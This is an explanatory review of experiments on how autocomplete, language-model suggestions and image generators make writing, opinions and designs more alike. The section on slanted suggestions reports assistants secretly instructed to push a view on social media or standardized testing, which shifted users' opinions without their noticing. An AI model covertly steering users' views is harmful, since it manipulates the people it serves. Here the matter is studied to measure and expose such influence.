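Someone writing an essay or a social media post has no original to follow, as a translator does, so a suggestion can change their point as well as their wording. In experiments with autocomplete, people wrote slightly shorter and more predictable captions, essays that were more alike, and posts that leaned toward the opinion in the suggestions. They also wrote faster, and in one experiment Indian writers used a more varied vocabulary.

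The simplest effect of autocomplete is that people accept suggested words, so part of the text comes from the program. Suggestions can also change the words people type themselves. For example, someone who has just seen "man" on the screen may type it instead of "hitter". Suggestions can even change what a person sets out to say, by leading them to drop a detail or argue a different point. Experiments rarely separate these effects, because there is no record of what the same person would have written without suggestions.

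### How autocomplete picks its words

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the text so far. A phone keyboard typically shows the three most likely words above the keys. Programs that suggest whole phrases add one word, work out the probabilities for the next, and repeat the process. Some always choose the most likely word, while others choose at random but favor likely words.

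In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) imagine someone describing a photo. The writer has typed "a tennis player is swinging his racket on a" and is about to add "green tennis court". The percentages below are invented.

| Next word | Model's probability | On the keyboard? | Share of writers who use it with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| tennis | 45% | yes | 55% |
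| court | 25% | yes | 25% |
| clay | 10% | yes | 10% |
| green | 5% | no | 2.5% |
| any other word | 15% | no | 7.5% |

The last column assumes that the model's probabilities match what people write on their own, and that half the people with an unlisted word in mind tap "tennis" instead. The chance that two writers choose the same word then rises from about 28% to about 38%. Every caption is still correct, but fewer mention that the court is green. This can happen again at the next word.

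### Captions with one word missing

Arnold and colleagues asked 109 people to caption 12 photos each on a touchscreen keyboard. Everyone wrote four captions with three suggestions always showing, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the model's confidence was fairly high. The researchers asked for specific, accurate and concise captions and paid a bonus for the best ones.

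The researchers had trained the model on image captions, but it had no access to the photos. They called a word predictable if the keyboard would have listed it before the writer typed its first letter. This test works for any text, so they could also apply it to the captions people wrote without suggestions.

| Average per caption | No suggestions | Always showing | Only when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
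| Words | 14.6 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| Predictable words | 7.9 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Unpredictable words | 6.7 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Share of words that were predictable | 55% | 61% | 57% |

Captions were more predictable when suggestions always appeared, mainly because they had about one fewer unpredictable word. The small rise in predictable words could be due to chance.

Arnold and colleagues suspect that people sometimes skip a word, such as "green" when the keyboard suggests "tennis" just before they type it, and sometimes replace an unusual word with a suggested one. In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the model would have created at least one chance to skip a word by offering the word after it. "Red" and "white" were among the unpredictable words most often at risk of being skipped. In an exploratory count, people also used about one fewer adjective in every three captions when suggestions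 were always showing.

The paper's sample captions illustrate the detail that more predictable text leaves out. One writer mentioned an "old brown train" and a "baby blue building", while a more predictable caption for the same photo was "a train pulling into a quaint train station".

The experiment is good evidence that suggestions changed the captions, because everyone used all three keyboards in varying order. But the word counts don't distinguish predictable words that people tapped from those they typed. They also don't show whether a writer who left out "green" lost the thought or decided it wasn't worth the effort. The photo fixed the subject, so writers had little room to change the message beyond such details.

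Shorter captions may also have been better, since the instructions asked people to be concise. Arnold and colleagues don't report quality ratings, and they didn't compare writers with each other.

The participants liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, the 109 participants chose the one without suggestions in only 20 of 327 answers. So at most 20 people thought the keyboard without suggestions was best for specificity, although participants used more adjectives with it.

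This model was trained only on captions, so its suggestions fitted the task unusually well. Arnold and colleagues don't claim that ordinary keyboards have the same effect, but they expect the influence to grow as predictions improve.

### Indian and American writers

Whole-phrase suggestions from a much stronger model could influence writers more. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four texts in English of at least 50 words each. Three were about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an e-mail asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 65 participants to receive suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they paused.

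To compare the texts, the researchers turned each one into a list of 3,072 numbers, much as Ha and colleagues' program did with social media posts. They measured the *cosine similarity* of each pair, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and decreases as their directions diverge. They also trained a program to guess the writer's country from these lists.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
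|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between an Indian and an American text | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, e-mails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

Texts also became more alike within each country. To see whether Indians or Americans shifted more toward the other group's writing, Agarwal and colleagues compared the texts each group wrote with suggestions to the texts the other group wrote without them. Suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than they moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing, though both effects were small.

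The result for the e-mails is striking because a request for leave mentions no festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's country. With suggestions, the program did barely better than the 55% it would have scored by labeling every writer Indian. That group had only 65 e-mails, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The significance tests make the change in similarity look more certain than it is, because they treat pairs of texts as independent. The 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions produced 1,104 pairs, and each person appears in many of them, so one unusual writer can shift the similarity of many pairs.

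Another weakness of cosine similarity is that it can rise with text length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same online comments to different lengths and found that, with some programs, the longer versions scored as much more alike. In their data, this effect accounted for most of an apparent convergence among conservative Reddit users. Text length probably doesn't explain the result for Indian and American writers, because Agarwal and colleagues report similar lengths in all four groups.

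*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays. Those who used InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, produced essays that were more alike in words and content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues, who analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models made the writing more uniform but left the core content the same.

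The experiment shows that the Indian and American participants' finished texts became more alike, but not that people changed their own wording. On average, suggestions supplied 53% of the characters in an Indian participant's text and 42% in an American's. Two texts that each take half their words from the same model will resemble each other even if the suggestions had no influence on the other half. The researchers' logs record which characters each person typed, so one could compare only those, but the paper compares whole texts.

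### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at whether suggestions changed what Indian participants wrote about. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first celebrity it suggested was almost always Western, and was never the person the participant eventually chose.

| Choices by Indian participants | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
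|---|---|---|
| Sushi as favorite food | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |
| Christmas as favorite festival | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
| An Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |

All three differences are in the direction expected from a Western model, but they are small enough to be due to chance. Most people typed past the first suggestion and wrote about what they liked. An experiment of this size could detect only a large change in people's choice of subject.

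Suggestions may have changed how participants described their subjects more than which subjects they chose. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, with suggestions, wrote of family gatherings and "joyous celebrations", but also mentioned lamps and fireworks. Biryani was described without suggestions as Malabar style, with nutmeg and lemon pickle, and with suggestions as having "rich flavors and spices".

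These losses matter more than a missing adjective because the questions about culture were meant to draw out such details. But the paper gives only examples, without counts, and the two texts in each example are by different people, so nobody knows whether the second writer would have mentioned Laxmi without the suggestions.

### Slanted suggestions and people's opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether suggestions can change a person's argument. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like Reddit. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that was secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused, the assistant's text appeared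 letter by letter, and the writer could accept it one word at a time.

Here the influence came more from the model's hidden instructions than from its tendency to suggest likely words. Of the full sentences it suggested, 86% supported the intended side.

Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence of the posts. Of the sentences by people who wrote alone, 28% argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. The researchers estimate that writers with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

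Some of this effect comes from people accepting the assistant's words. On average, people took 11.5% of their sentences entirely from the assistant and wrote another 25% together with it. The effect was also larger among people who finished in under 160 seconds than among those who took four to six minutes (0.38 against 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1). Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience explains only part of the effect. However, accepting suggestions saves time, so people who relied on them heavily would tend to finish faster anyway.

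A survey after the task gives better evidence of an effect on people's thinking, because the assistant suggested no answers in it. Of the people who had used the favorable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

Even this doesn't prove that people set out to say something different. They may have accepted a few suggested sentences and then adjusted their opinion to match, one of the explanations Jakesch and colleagues consider. People who wrote alone tended to start with praise and end with criticism. Those with the critical assistant were more negative from the first sentence but also grew more critical toward the end, so they seem to have kept the usual structure while writing more negatively.

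The experiment measured which side people favored, not how many different arguments they considered. Someone with a slanted assistant could have mentioned more benefits of social media than they would have thought of alone. No group used a neutral assistant, so the results also don't show how ordinary autocomplete affects the range of arguments.

Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Even when it contradicted their own views, more than half agreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, and only about 20% thought it had affected their argument.

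### Influence without accepted words

Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, ran two further experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored the tests, some wrote alone, and some read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing alone.

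The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone. The list had a weaker effect, which suggests that the shift came not only from new arguments but also from writing alongside the suggestions.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. This is the clearest evidence that suggestions can influence people who don't accept them. People chose whether to accept suggestions, so this group may differ from the rest. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the group that accepted nothing probably started out more opposed to the tests, which would make a shift in favor of the tests harder to see.

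Weeks before the writing task in the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved toward its side, while those of people who wrote alone didn't change. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterward made no difference.

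Both experiments measured only short-term effects. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model could sway a whole population if enough people used it. Opinions would become more alike only if most people used models with the same slant. In the 2023 experiment, the two assistants made their users' opinions less alike.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, came closest to observing how people decide what to say. They analyzed 1,291 sessions with slanted assistants and interviewed 19 other writers while replaying each person's session. Writers often read a suggestion before they had finished thinking of their own ideas. They then decided whether they agreed, and built on the suggestion if they did. One TurboVis analyst described a similar interruption, in which a suggested chart drew attention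 away from a planned one.

Topics that came up in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for accepted text. Part of this link may come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the model continues what the person has already typed. Someone who begins a sentence about loneliness will probably see suggestions about loneliness, and would have written about it anyway. The interviews make it less likely that this explains the whole link, but 19 people are too few to show how often suggestions influence what people write about.

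The writers in the interviews felt in full control because they could always edit the text, but that feeling did not indicate how much the suggestions had influenced them.

### What writers gain

Autocomplete saves time. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian participants took an average of 180 seconds per text with suggestions and 278 without, and Americans took 161 and 232. Arnold and colleagues also found that suggestions sped up typing overall, though less for fast typists. The keyboard without suggestions produced a third of all captions but 59% of the 124 that had typos. Participants in both experiments were online workers paid a fixed amount, so they had a reason to finish quickly and may have accepted more suggestions than people would in a letter they cared about.

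People writing in a second language may gain the most from suggestions. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021) compared native and non-native writers of English. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it found that suggestions were more useful to the non-native writers, who also used them more. In the later experiment, Indian participants likewise accepted more suggestions than Americans, but gained less speed from each one. Sounding American may be acceptable in a leave request, but it is less so in an essay about Diwali.

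Some writers report that suggestions gave them new words. In *Machine-in-the-Loop Rewriting for Creative Image Captioning* (2021), people marked part of their own caption and received three alternatives. One said the program "offered me words that I hadn't considered", while another complained that it had replaced "bright yellow" with red. Such comments show that suggestions can widen a writer's choice of words, but not how often they do. *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022) cites a study of a tool that shows writers related pictures, sounds and text. In that study, the tool helped people who were stuck even when they didn't accept the suggested text.

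A poor suggestion can also make a writer think. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) describes a hypothetical writer who asks for a more engaging introduction and gets "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". Seeing how empty these phrases are, she asks herself what exactly should be engaging. This depends on the writer stopping to judge the suggestion, but in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people made more than two thirds of their rejections within half a second, probably without considering the suggestions.

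The best-measured evidence that suggestions can widen writing comes from the same experiment. Indian participants who wrote alone repeated words more than Americans did, measured by type-token ratio. With suggestions, their vocabulary became more varied and the gap closed, while the Americans' ratio stayed about the same. Agarwal and colleagues count this as homogenization because a difference between the groups disappeared. For an individual Indian writer, it means a more varied text, though the model wrote about half of it.

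## Image generators and design fixation

Unlike autocomplete, which offers a few words at a time, an image generator turns a short description into a finished picture. Designers who see a finished example tend to repeat its features, often without noticing. In a 2024 experiment, people who used either an image generator or ordinary image search repeated more of an example than people who worked unaided. A later study of poster design reported that AI reduced fixation, but it did not measure copying.

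### Copying an example, flaws included

David Jansson and Steven Smith introduced the term "design fixation" in 1991. They asked people to design things such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for the blind and a spill-proof coffee cup. Everyone worked alone from a written problem, and some also saw a picture of an existing solution. The participants were senior mechanical engineering students and, in one experiment, professional engineers, according to *Idea Fixation in Design*.

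People who had seen a picture produced about as many designs as people who hadn't, but their designs looked more like the picture. They even repeated flaws that the researchers had deliberately included, such as features that contradicted the written problem. Instructions to avoid particular features didn't stop them, and the copying made their designs worse, so it was probably unintended. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* notes that the effect appeared in four design problems, and that Smith and others later extended the work to inventing toys and imaginary creatures.

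One proposed explanation is that the example stays active in memory. Someone who has just looked at a robot will think of antennas sooner than wings. Consistent with this, *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that people become less fixated if they set a task aside and do something unrelated, perhaps because the first idea fades.

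An idea already in mind may also block others. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which most expert chess players chose a familiar five-move win and overlooked a three-move one. Such experts often believe they are still looking for a better solution.

Finally, a designer who sees an example picture next to the instructions may reasonably conclude that an acceptable answer looks like that. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people also repeated features that the researchers had told them to avoid.

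Designers may copy an example's features even if the example doesn't block other ideas. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* gives two possible explanations in its subtitle, unconscious conformity or "a product of sampling probability". If people draw ideas from memory partly at random, an example could make its own features more likely to come up without suppressing other ideas. A designer with enough time would then still reach those ideas.

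### Sixty people draw a chatbot

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether an image generator helps people move beyond an example they have seen. The 60 participants were mostly students with some visual design experience, though few had worked in the industry. Each had 20 minutes to sketch as many different avatars as possible for a "kind, loving, caring, and intelligent" chatbot. The instructions included a picture of a cute robot captioned "for reference only".

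Twenty people had only pens and paper, 20 could also search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney V4. Midjourney returned four pictures for each typed description, or prompt.

Together, the participants drew 277 sketches. Two raters counted how many of the example's 14 main features each sketch contained, and two raters sorted the sketches into 83 kinds by appearance. The researchers then calculated four scores:

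**Design fixation** = features shared with the example ÷ 14

**Fluency** = number of sketches

**Variety** = (kinds of sketch the person drew − 1) ÷ 82

**Originality** = 1 − (other participants who drew the same kind ÷ 59)

For example, a participant who draws two cats, a dragon and a cloud has made three kinds of sketch, so her variety is 2/82, or 2.4%. If one cat has seven of the robot's 14 features, that sketch's fixation score is 50%. If six of the other 59 participants also drew a cat, the sketch's originality is about 90%. Variety measures individual diversity, while originality is closer to collective diversity.

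The figures below convert the published estimates into ordinary units. The numbers of sketches in the first two columns are approximate.

| | No aid | Image search | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example's features in a typical sketch (out of 14) | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Sketches per person | 5.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Kinds of sketch per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Average originality | 86% | 85% | 83% |

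The clearest result is for fixation. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis, which estimates how probable an effect is, and found a probability of nearly 100% that Midjourney increased fixation and 98% that image search did. But sketches by Midjourney users had only about 0.3 more of the robot's features than those by image search users, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. The experiment is good evidence that looking at pictures increased fixation, but it is only weak evidence that AI pictures increase it more than ordinary ones do.

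Midjourney users probably also drew fewer and less varied sketches than people without help, though the evidence is weaker (probabilities of 76% and 86%). Image search reduced both scores more, yet the paper concludes that the AI group had lower fluency and variety than both other groups. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that AI-assisted designs had less variety than those made with image search, although the estimates show they had more.

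Much of the drop in the number of sketches comes from time lost to typing prompts or scrolling through pictures, as suggestions may have taken up time in the TurboVis experiment. Midjourney users drew about as many sketches per minute of sketching as people without help. The loss of originality was about three percentage points, which Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call negligible.

The fixation score can overstate copying, because almost any character has eyes and a mouth. Someone who draws a woman's face shares those features with the robot without having copied it. The unaided group gives a rough idea of how much overlap to expect, but that group had also seen the robot. Since everyone saw it, the experiment shows that Midjourney didn't free people from an example, but not whether a generator causes fixation in someone who starts without one.

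### How the prompt carries the example

A person has to describe a picture before an image generator can produce it, and by then the example they were shown may already have influenced them. Suppose someone reads the instructions, looks at the example robot and types "kind loving caring robot", as one participant did. Midjourney returns four robots with color, texture and expression, and the person draws one of them. The idea of a robot still came from the example, even though the generator supplied all the detail.

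Participants typed 117 prompts, averaging 3.5 words each. Two thirds of the prompts contained a word from the instructions or a term for a robot or chatbot. Of the 468 pictures generated, 206 (44%) showed humanoid robots similar to the example.

Refining a prompt didn't necessarily help. One participant asked for an intelligent robot, found that the results looked clever but not kind, and asked for a caring one. His third prompt was "Baymax", the inflatable robot from a Disney film. Another participant said of his method, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it."

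Sketches tended to have more of the robot's features when the pictures just before them did (a correlation of 0.56). This doesn't prove that the pictures caused the resemblance, since someone set on drawing a robot will both ask for robots and draw them.

Better evidence that the pictures influenced people comes from participants whose drawings didn't resemble the example robot. One typed "goddess" into Midjourney and then drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled its pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this *fixation displacement*, because the person has stopped copying the original example and started copying the generator's output. The fixation score doesn't capture this, since a woman's face has little in common with the robot. The score may therefore understate how much Midjourney users copied, but the paper describes only individual cases of displacement and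 doesn't report how often it happened.

*Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) argues that generative AI exhibits design fixation too. If so, even an open-ended prompt could return a limited range of pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suspect that Midjourney's polished images made copying more likely, because earlier studies linked complete, detailed examples to fixation. They suggest asking for rough, abstract or partial images instead, but didn't test this.

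Some people did use the generator to explore. One participant began with prompts such as "dragon", moved on to the idea of intelligence, got an Einstein-themed robot and dropped it. The final sketch was abstract and looked nothing like the example. In all, 39 prompts contained neither a robot term nor a word from the instructions.

### Posters and the opposite result

In *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Ru (2026) compares this experiment with one by Hou and colleagues. Ru summarizes the Hou study as linking AI to less fixation and more divergent thinking (the search for many different ideas). Ru notes that the two studies involve different tasks, and their details show that they also measure different things.

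In the first of two experiments by Hou and colleagues, 192 students, 84 of them studying design, made a poster to promote a rural county in southeast China. Everyone first saw the same information about the county and some example poster ideas. They came up with ideas in the first stage and turned their preferred idea into a finished poster in the second. The researchers randomly gave people an image generator for the first stage, the second, both or neither. The second experiment repeated this with 120 professional designers, who made an advertisement for a local farm product.

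Three professional designers rated the work from each stage for novelty, relevance and complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. After the ideas stage, students with AI scored between 0.8 and 1.3 points higher for novelty than students who never had it. The difference was about the same for design students and other students. Among the professional participants, it was about 2.7 points.

Screen recordings showed that professionals tried an average of 3.67 ideas with AI and 1.85 without, and students also tried more with AI. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that AI reduced fixation. But they didn't count how many features people copied from the example posters, so someone could have tried four ideas that all resembled the same example.

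| | Avatar experiment | Poster experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 people, mostly students | 192 students and 120 professionals |
| Stage of AI use | Early ideas | Early ideas, the finished design, or both |
| Time for early ideas | 20 minutes for everyone | Varied between people |
| Evidence about fixation | Features shared with the example | Number of ideas tried |
| Evidence about new ideas | How few other people had the same idea | Designers' ratings of novelty |

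Differences in expertise probably don't explain the opposite results, because AI improved the ratings of both novices and professionals in the poster experiments. The design stage probably doesn't explain them either, since both studies tested AI in the search for early ideas. The choice of generator is also an unlikely explanation, because Hou and colleagues found the benefit with both Stable Diffusion V1.1 and Midjourney V6.1.

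Time may explain much of the difference in the number of ideas. Judging from the published averages, students spent about twelve minutes on the ideas stage with AI and between six and seven without it. With AI, they tried about 50% more ideas in nearly twice the time. Under a fixed time limit, as in the avatar experiment, AI might not have increased the number of ideas at all.

The two studies also count ideas differently. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues counted only what people drew by hand. If they had counted every prompt as an idea tried, the Midjourney group would have averaged almost six ideas, plus any drawn without a prompt, and could have had more than the unaided group.

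Novelty ratings and originality scores can also move in opposite directions. A judge may find a poster striking even if many other people using the same generator made similar ones. Experiments with written ideas have found both better ideas and less collective diversity. Hou and colleagues don't report how similar the posters were.

The ratings may also partly reflect polish. At the end of the ideas stage, people with AI could probably submit finished-looking pictures, while the others had preliminary sketches. In the second stage, professionals who had used AI for ideas improved by about one point less than those who never had it, which suggests that some of their early lead came from polish. But they still led by about 1.6 points, so polish in the first stage probably doesn't account for the whole lead.

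The second stage went worse for experts. Design students who had AI only for the finished poster spent 57% more time on it than those without AI, with no significant gain in ratings. The professionals also took longer and made more revisions (16.3 compared with 13.0). Hou and colleagues attribute this to experts' fixed working methods, which AI disrupts. The experts may also have revised more because the generator's output needed more correcting.

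In the avatar experiment, people copied more of one example, and in the poster experiments, people tried more ideas and impressed the judges, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Ru suggests that both effects could occur in a single session, because AI could open up new directions while crowding out ideas that a person had begun to develop. To test this, researchers would need to record people's ideas before they used AI. They would also need a comparison group, because people drop ideas when they work alone too. In the avatar experiment, only ten of the Midjourney group's sketches came before the first prompt.

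### A simulated focus group

If the user's prompt limits the results, a program could add ideas from another source. Several tools try to widen the range of suggestions, starting from what the user has typed. Luminate proposes dimensions along which to vary an idea, and DesignAID generates diverse ideas from the user's text. Choi, Zou and colleagues (2026) object in *FocusGen* that such tools can still miss what a designer hasn't thought to look for.

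FocusGen simulates an audience of invented people, called personas. Each persona is a set of instructions for a language model that specifies an age, an occupation and other details based on US census data, plus a made-up life story. The designer describes the task, chooses which kinds of personas to include and writes interview questions, such as what matters most to the persona in a bedroom. The language model then answers as each persona.

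The program then makes a separate picture for each persona. It compares the picture with the persona's stated preferences, rewrites the prompt and tries again, up to five times, then chooses the best version. A carpenter persona might ask for natural wood, for example, and the designer can read that request next to the resulting bedroom. The final display shows all the pictures together.

Choi and colleagues tested whether personas add variety by comparing sets of nine pictures made with personas to sets made with a general instruction to be imaginative. They used CLIP, a program that turns pictures into lists of numbers, to measure how far apart the pictures in each set were. The average distance was 0.19 with personas and 0.12 without, an increase of 58%. The gap was widest for interior design (0.14 compared with 0.05). Twenty people also compared the sets by eye, and they chose the persona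 sets as more varied significantly more often.

However, the persona prompts were also much longer, and their text differed from picture to picture. Longer and more varied prompts might have produced more varied pictures even without describing an audience. CLIP distance also doesn't measure quality, since random pictures that ignored the task would score well too.

Another test showed that the wording of the questions matters. With one open question about people's most important preferences, the pictures were more varied than with separate questions about things like colors, furniture and lighting. This held for preferences from real people and from personas. In both cases, though, real people's preferences led to more varied pictures:

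| Average distance between pictures | Specific questions | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences from real people | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Preferences from personas | 0.15 | 0.19 |

When personas and people both answered the open question, the pictures based on personas were about half to two thirds as varied as those based on people for logos, interiors and food. One likely reason is that a single language model produces all the personas.

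These tests measure what FocusGen shows, not whether designers think more broadly. Counts of the charts on Voyager's screen have the same limitation. Seeing 20 to 30 finished pictures could also give designers more to copy, and Choi and colleagues didn't measure how closely designers' own concepts followed the pictures.

Sixteen creative professionals tried FocusGen after doing the same task with an AI tool of their choice. They largely agreed that it suggested ideas they hadn't thought of (6.1 out of 7). One was impressed by a persona with an engineering background that led to a coffee festival poster built around a caffeine molecule. But when asked whether FocusGen was more effective than repeatedly changing a prompt, their answers averaged 3.9, close to neutral. Choi and colleagues don't compare the results of the two sessions because everyone used FocusGen second and the tools differed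 in many other ways. The participants also came from outside the United States, so some ideas may have seemed new because the personas were American.

Some of the surprises may be stereotypes. When two participants designing a mascot for a beauty fair switched the personas' gender, robots appeared in the results for the first time, and the delighted participants adopted the idea. Choi and colleagues warn that a stereotyped association can look like a discovery in a tool that rewards surprise. They also haven't shown that the personas' tastes match those of real groups, though one participant called FocusGen a good way to "understand how people think without directly conducting user research".

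## Idea generation with language models: better ideas, less variety

Unlike the poster experiments, experiments with written ideas have measured variety across people as well as quality. People's ideas are often rated higher when they use a language model, but in several of these experiments the ideas were also more alike. How much variety is lost depends on the model and on how people use it.

### Turning ideas into numbers

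Most of these studies measure variety much as Agarwal and colleagues did, by turning each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and comparing the vectors. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three products for college students: an adjustable book holder called BookBuddy, a laptop riser, and the Hydration Harness, a strap that connects a water bottle to a backpack. The paper's vectors each have 512 numbers, none with an obvious meaning, so the table below uses three invented scores instead.

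| Idea | Posture | Drinking | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookBuddy | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Laptop riser | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Hydration Harness | 0 | 4 | 3 |

**Cosine similarity** = sum of the products of matching scores ÷ (length of the first vector × length of the second)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared scores, which is 5 for all three ideas. The similarity of BookBuddy and the riser is (4 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. The similarity is 0.36 for BookBuddy and the harness, and 0.48 for the riser and the harness. The three similarities average 0.60, so diversity, which is 1 minus the average, is 0.40. If a tablet stand with the same scores as BookBuddy replaced the harness, diversity would fall to about 0.03.

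The 0.40 measures individual diversity if one student thought of all three products, and collective diversity if three students thought of one each. Some studies instead compare each idea with the average vector of all the others. BookBuddy scores 0.77 by that method, but its two pairwise similarities average 0.66, so scores from different methods aren't comparable.

Similarity between vectors can also reflect wording rather than meaning. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives the example of two people who both proposed eating more fruit every day. Their ideas had a similarity score of only 0.37 because they were worded differently. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

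Deng and colleagues sort product ideas by field, by the need they serve and by the form of the product, then count the categories. The gap in variety between people and a language model was two to three times as large when measured with vectors as with categories. To remove differences in style, Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rewrite both the human and the AI ideas in their study. Between 80% and 90% of the gap remained, so style alone doesn't explain it. But rewriting wouldn't remove the sensors and apps that make the vectors of two different devices similar.

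Neither method shows where an idea came from, so a person who invents the Hydration Harness gets the same score as one who copies it from the screen.

### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third wrote alone. The others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, either once or up to five times, but couldn't copy and paste the ideas. Of the participants who could ask for ideas, 88% requested at least one.

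Another 600 people rated the stories for novelty and "usefulness" without knowing which writers had used AI. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its readers and whether it could become a published book.

| Change compared with writing alone | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

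The ratings rose most for people who had scored low on a short creativity test before writing, while the most creative writers gained little or nothing.

All the changes in the table are statistically significant, but an increase in similarity of less than one point is hard to interpret on its own. Doshi and Hauser point out that the scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase is about a tenth of that range. Because the range depends only on the two most extreme stories, this doesn't mean that a tenth of the variety disappeared.

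Writers with access to AI also produced stories about four points closer to GPT-4's ideas, so they seem to have anchored on what they read. GPT-4 received the same request for every writer on a topic, so people who write their own requests might get more varied ideas.

The experiment measures only collective diversity. Each writer submitted one story, so nobody knows how many plots they considered or whether reading GPT-4's idea stopped them from thinking of others.

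### Nine Build-a-Breeze Castles

A reanalysis of another set of experiments, by Lee and Chung, found more obvious repetition. People in those experiments did small creative tasks with ChatGPT, with a web search or without help. Judges rated the ideas made with ChatGPT as significantly more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues report gains of 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*.

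Each participant had submitted one idea, and the judges had rated each idea's creativity. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch compared the ideas with each other. ChatGPT significantly reduced variety in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments, according to *New in Nature*, from their research institute, the Mack Institute.

In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas from people using ChatGPT, 94% overlapped with someone else's, and nine people called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas were all different when people worked without ChatGPT. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, Terwiesch warned that people who rely on ChatGPT as their only creative advisor will soon run out of ideas.

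Nine people are unlikely to have invented the same name independently, so they probably took it from ChatGPT. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT made the submitted ideas more alike, but weaker evidence that it changed what people were able to think of, since some may have stopped thinking once they had a good answer.

Outside help doesn't always reduce variety. In Axios' *Study* (2025), the people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most distinct concepts. This may be because two people searching the web rarely read the same pages.

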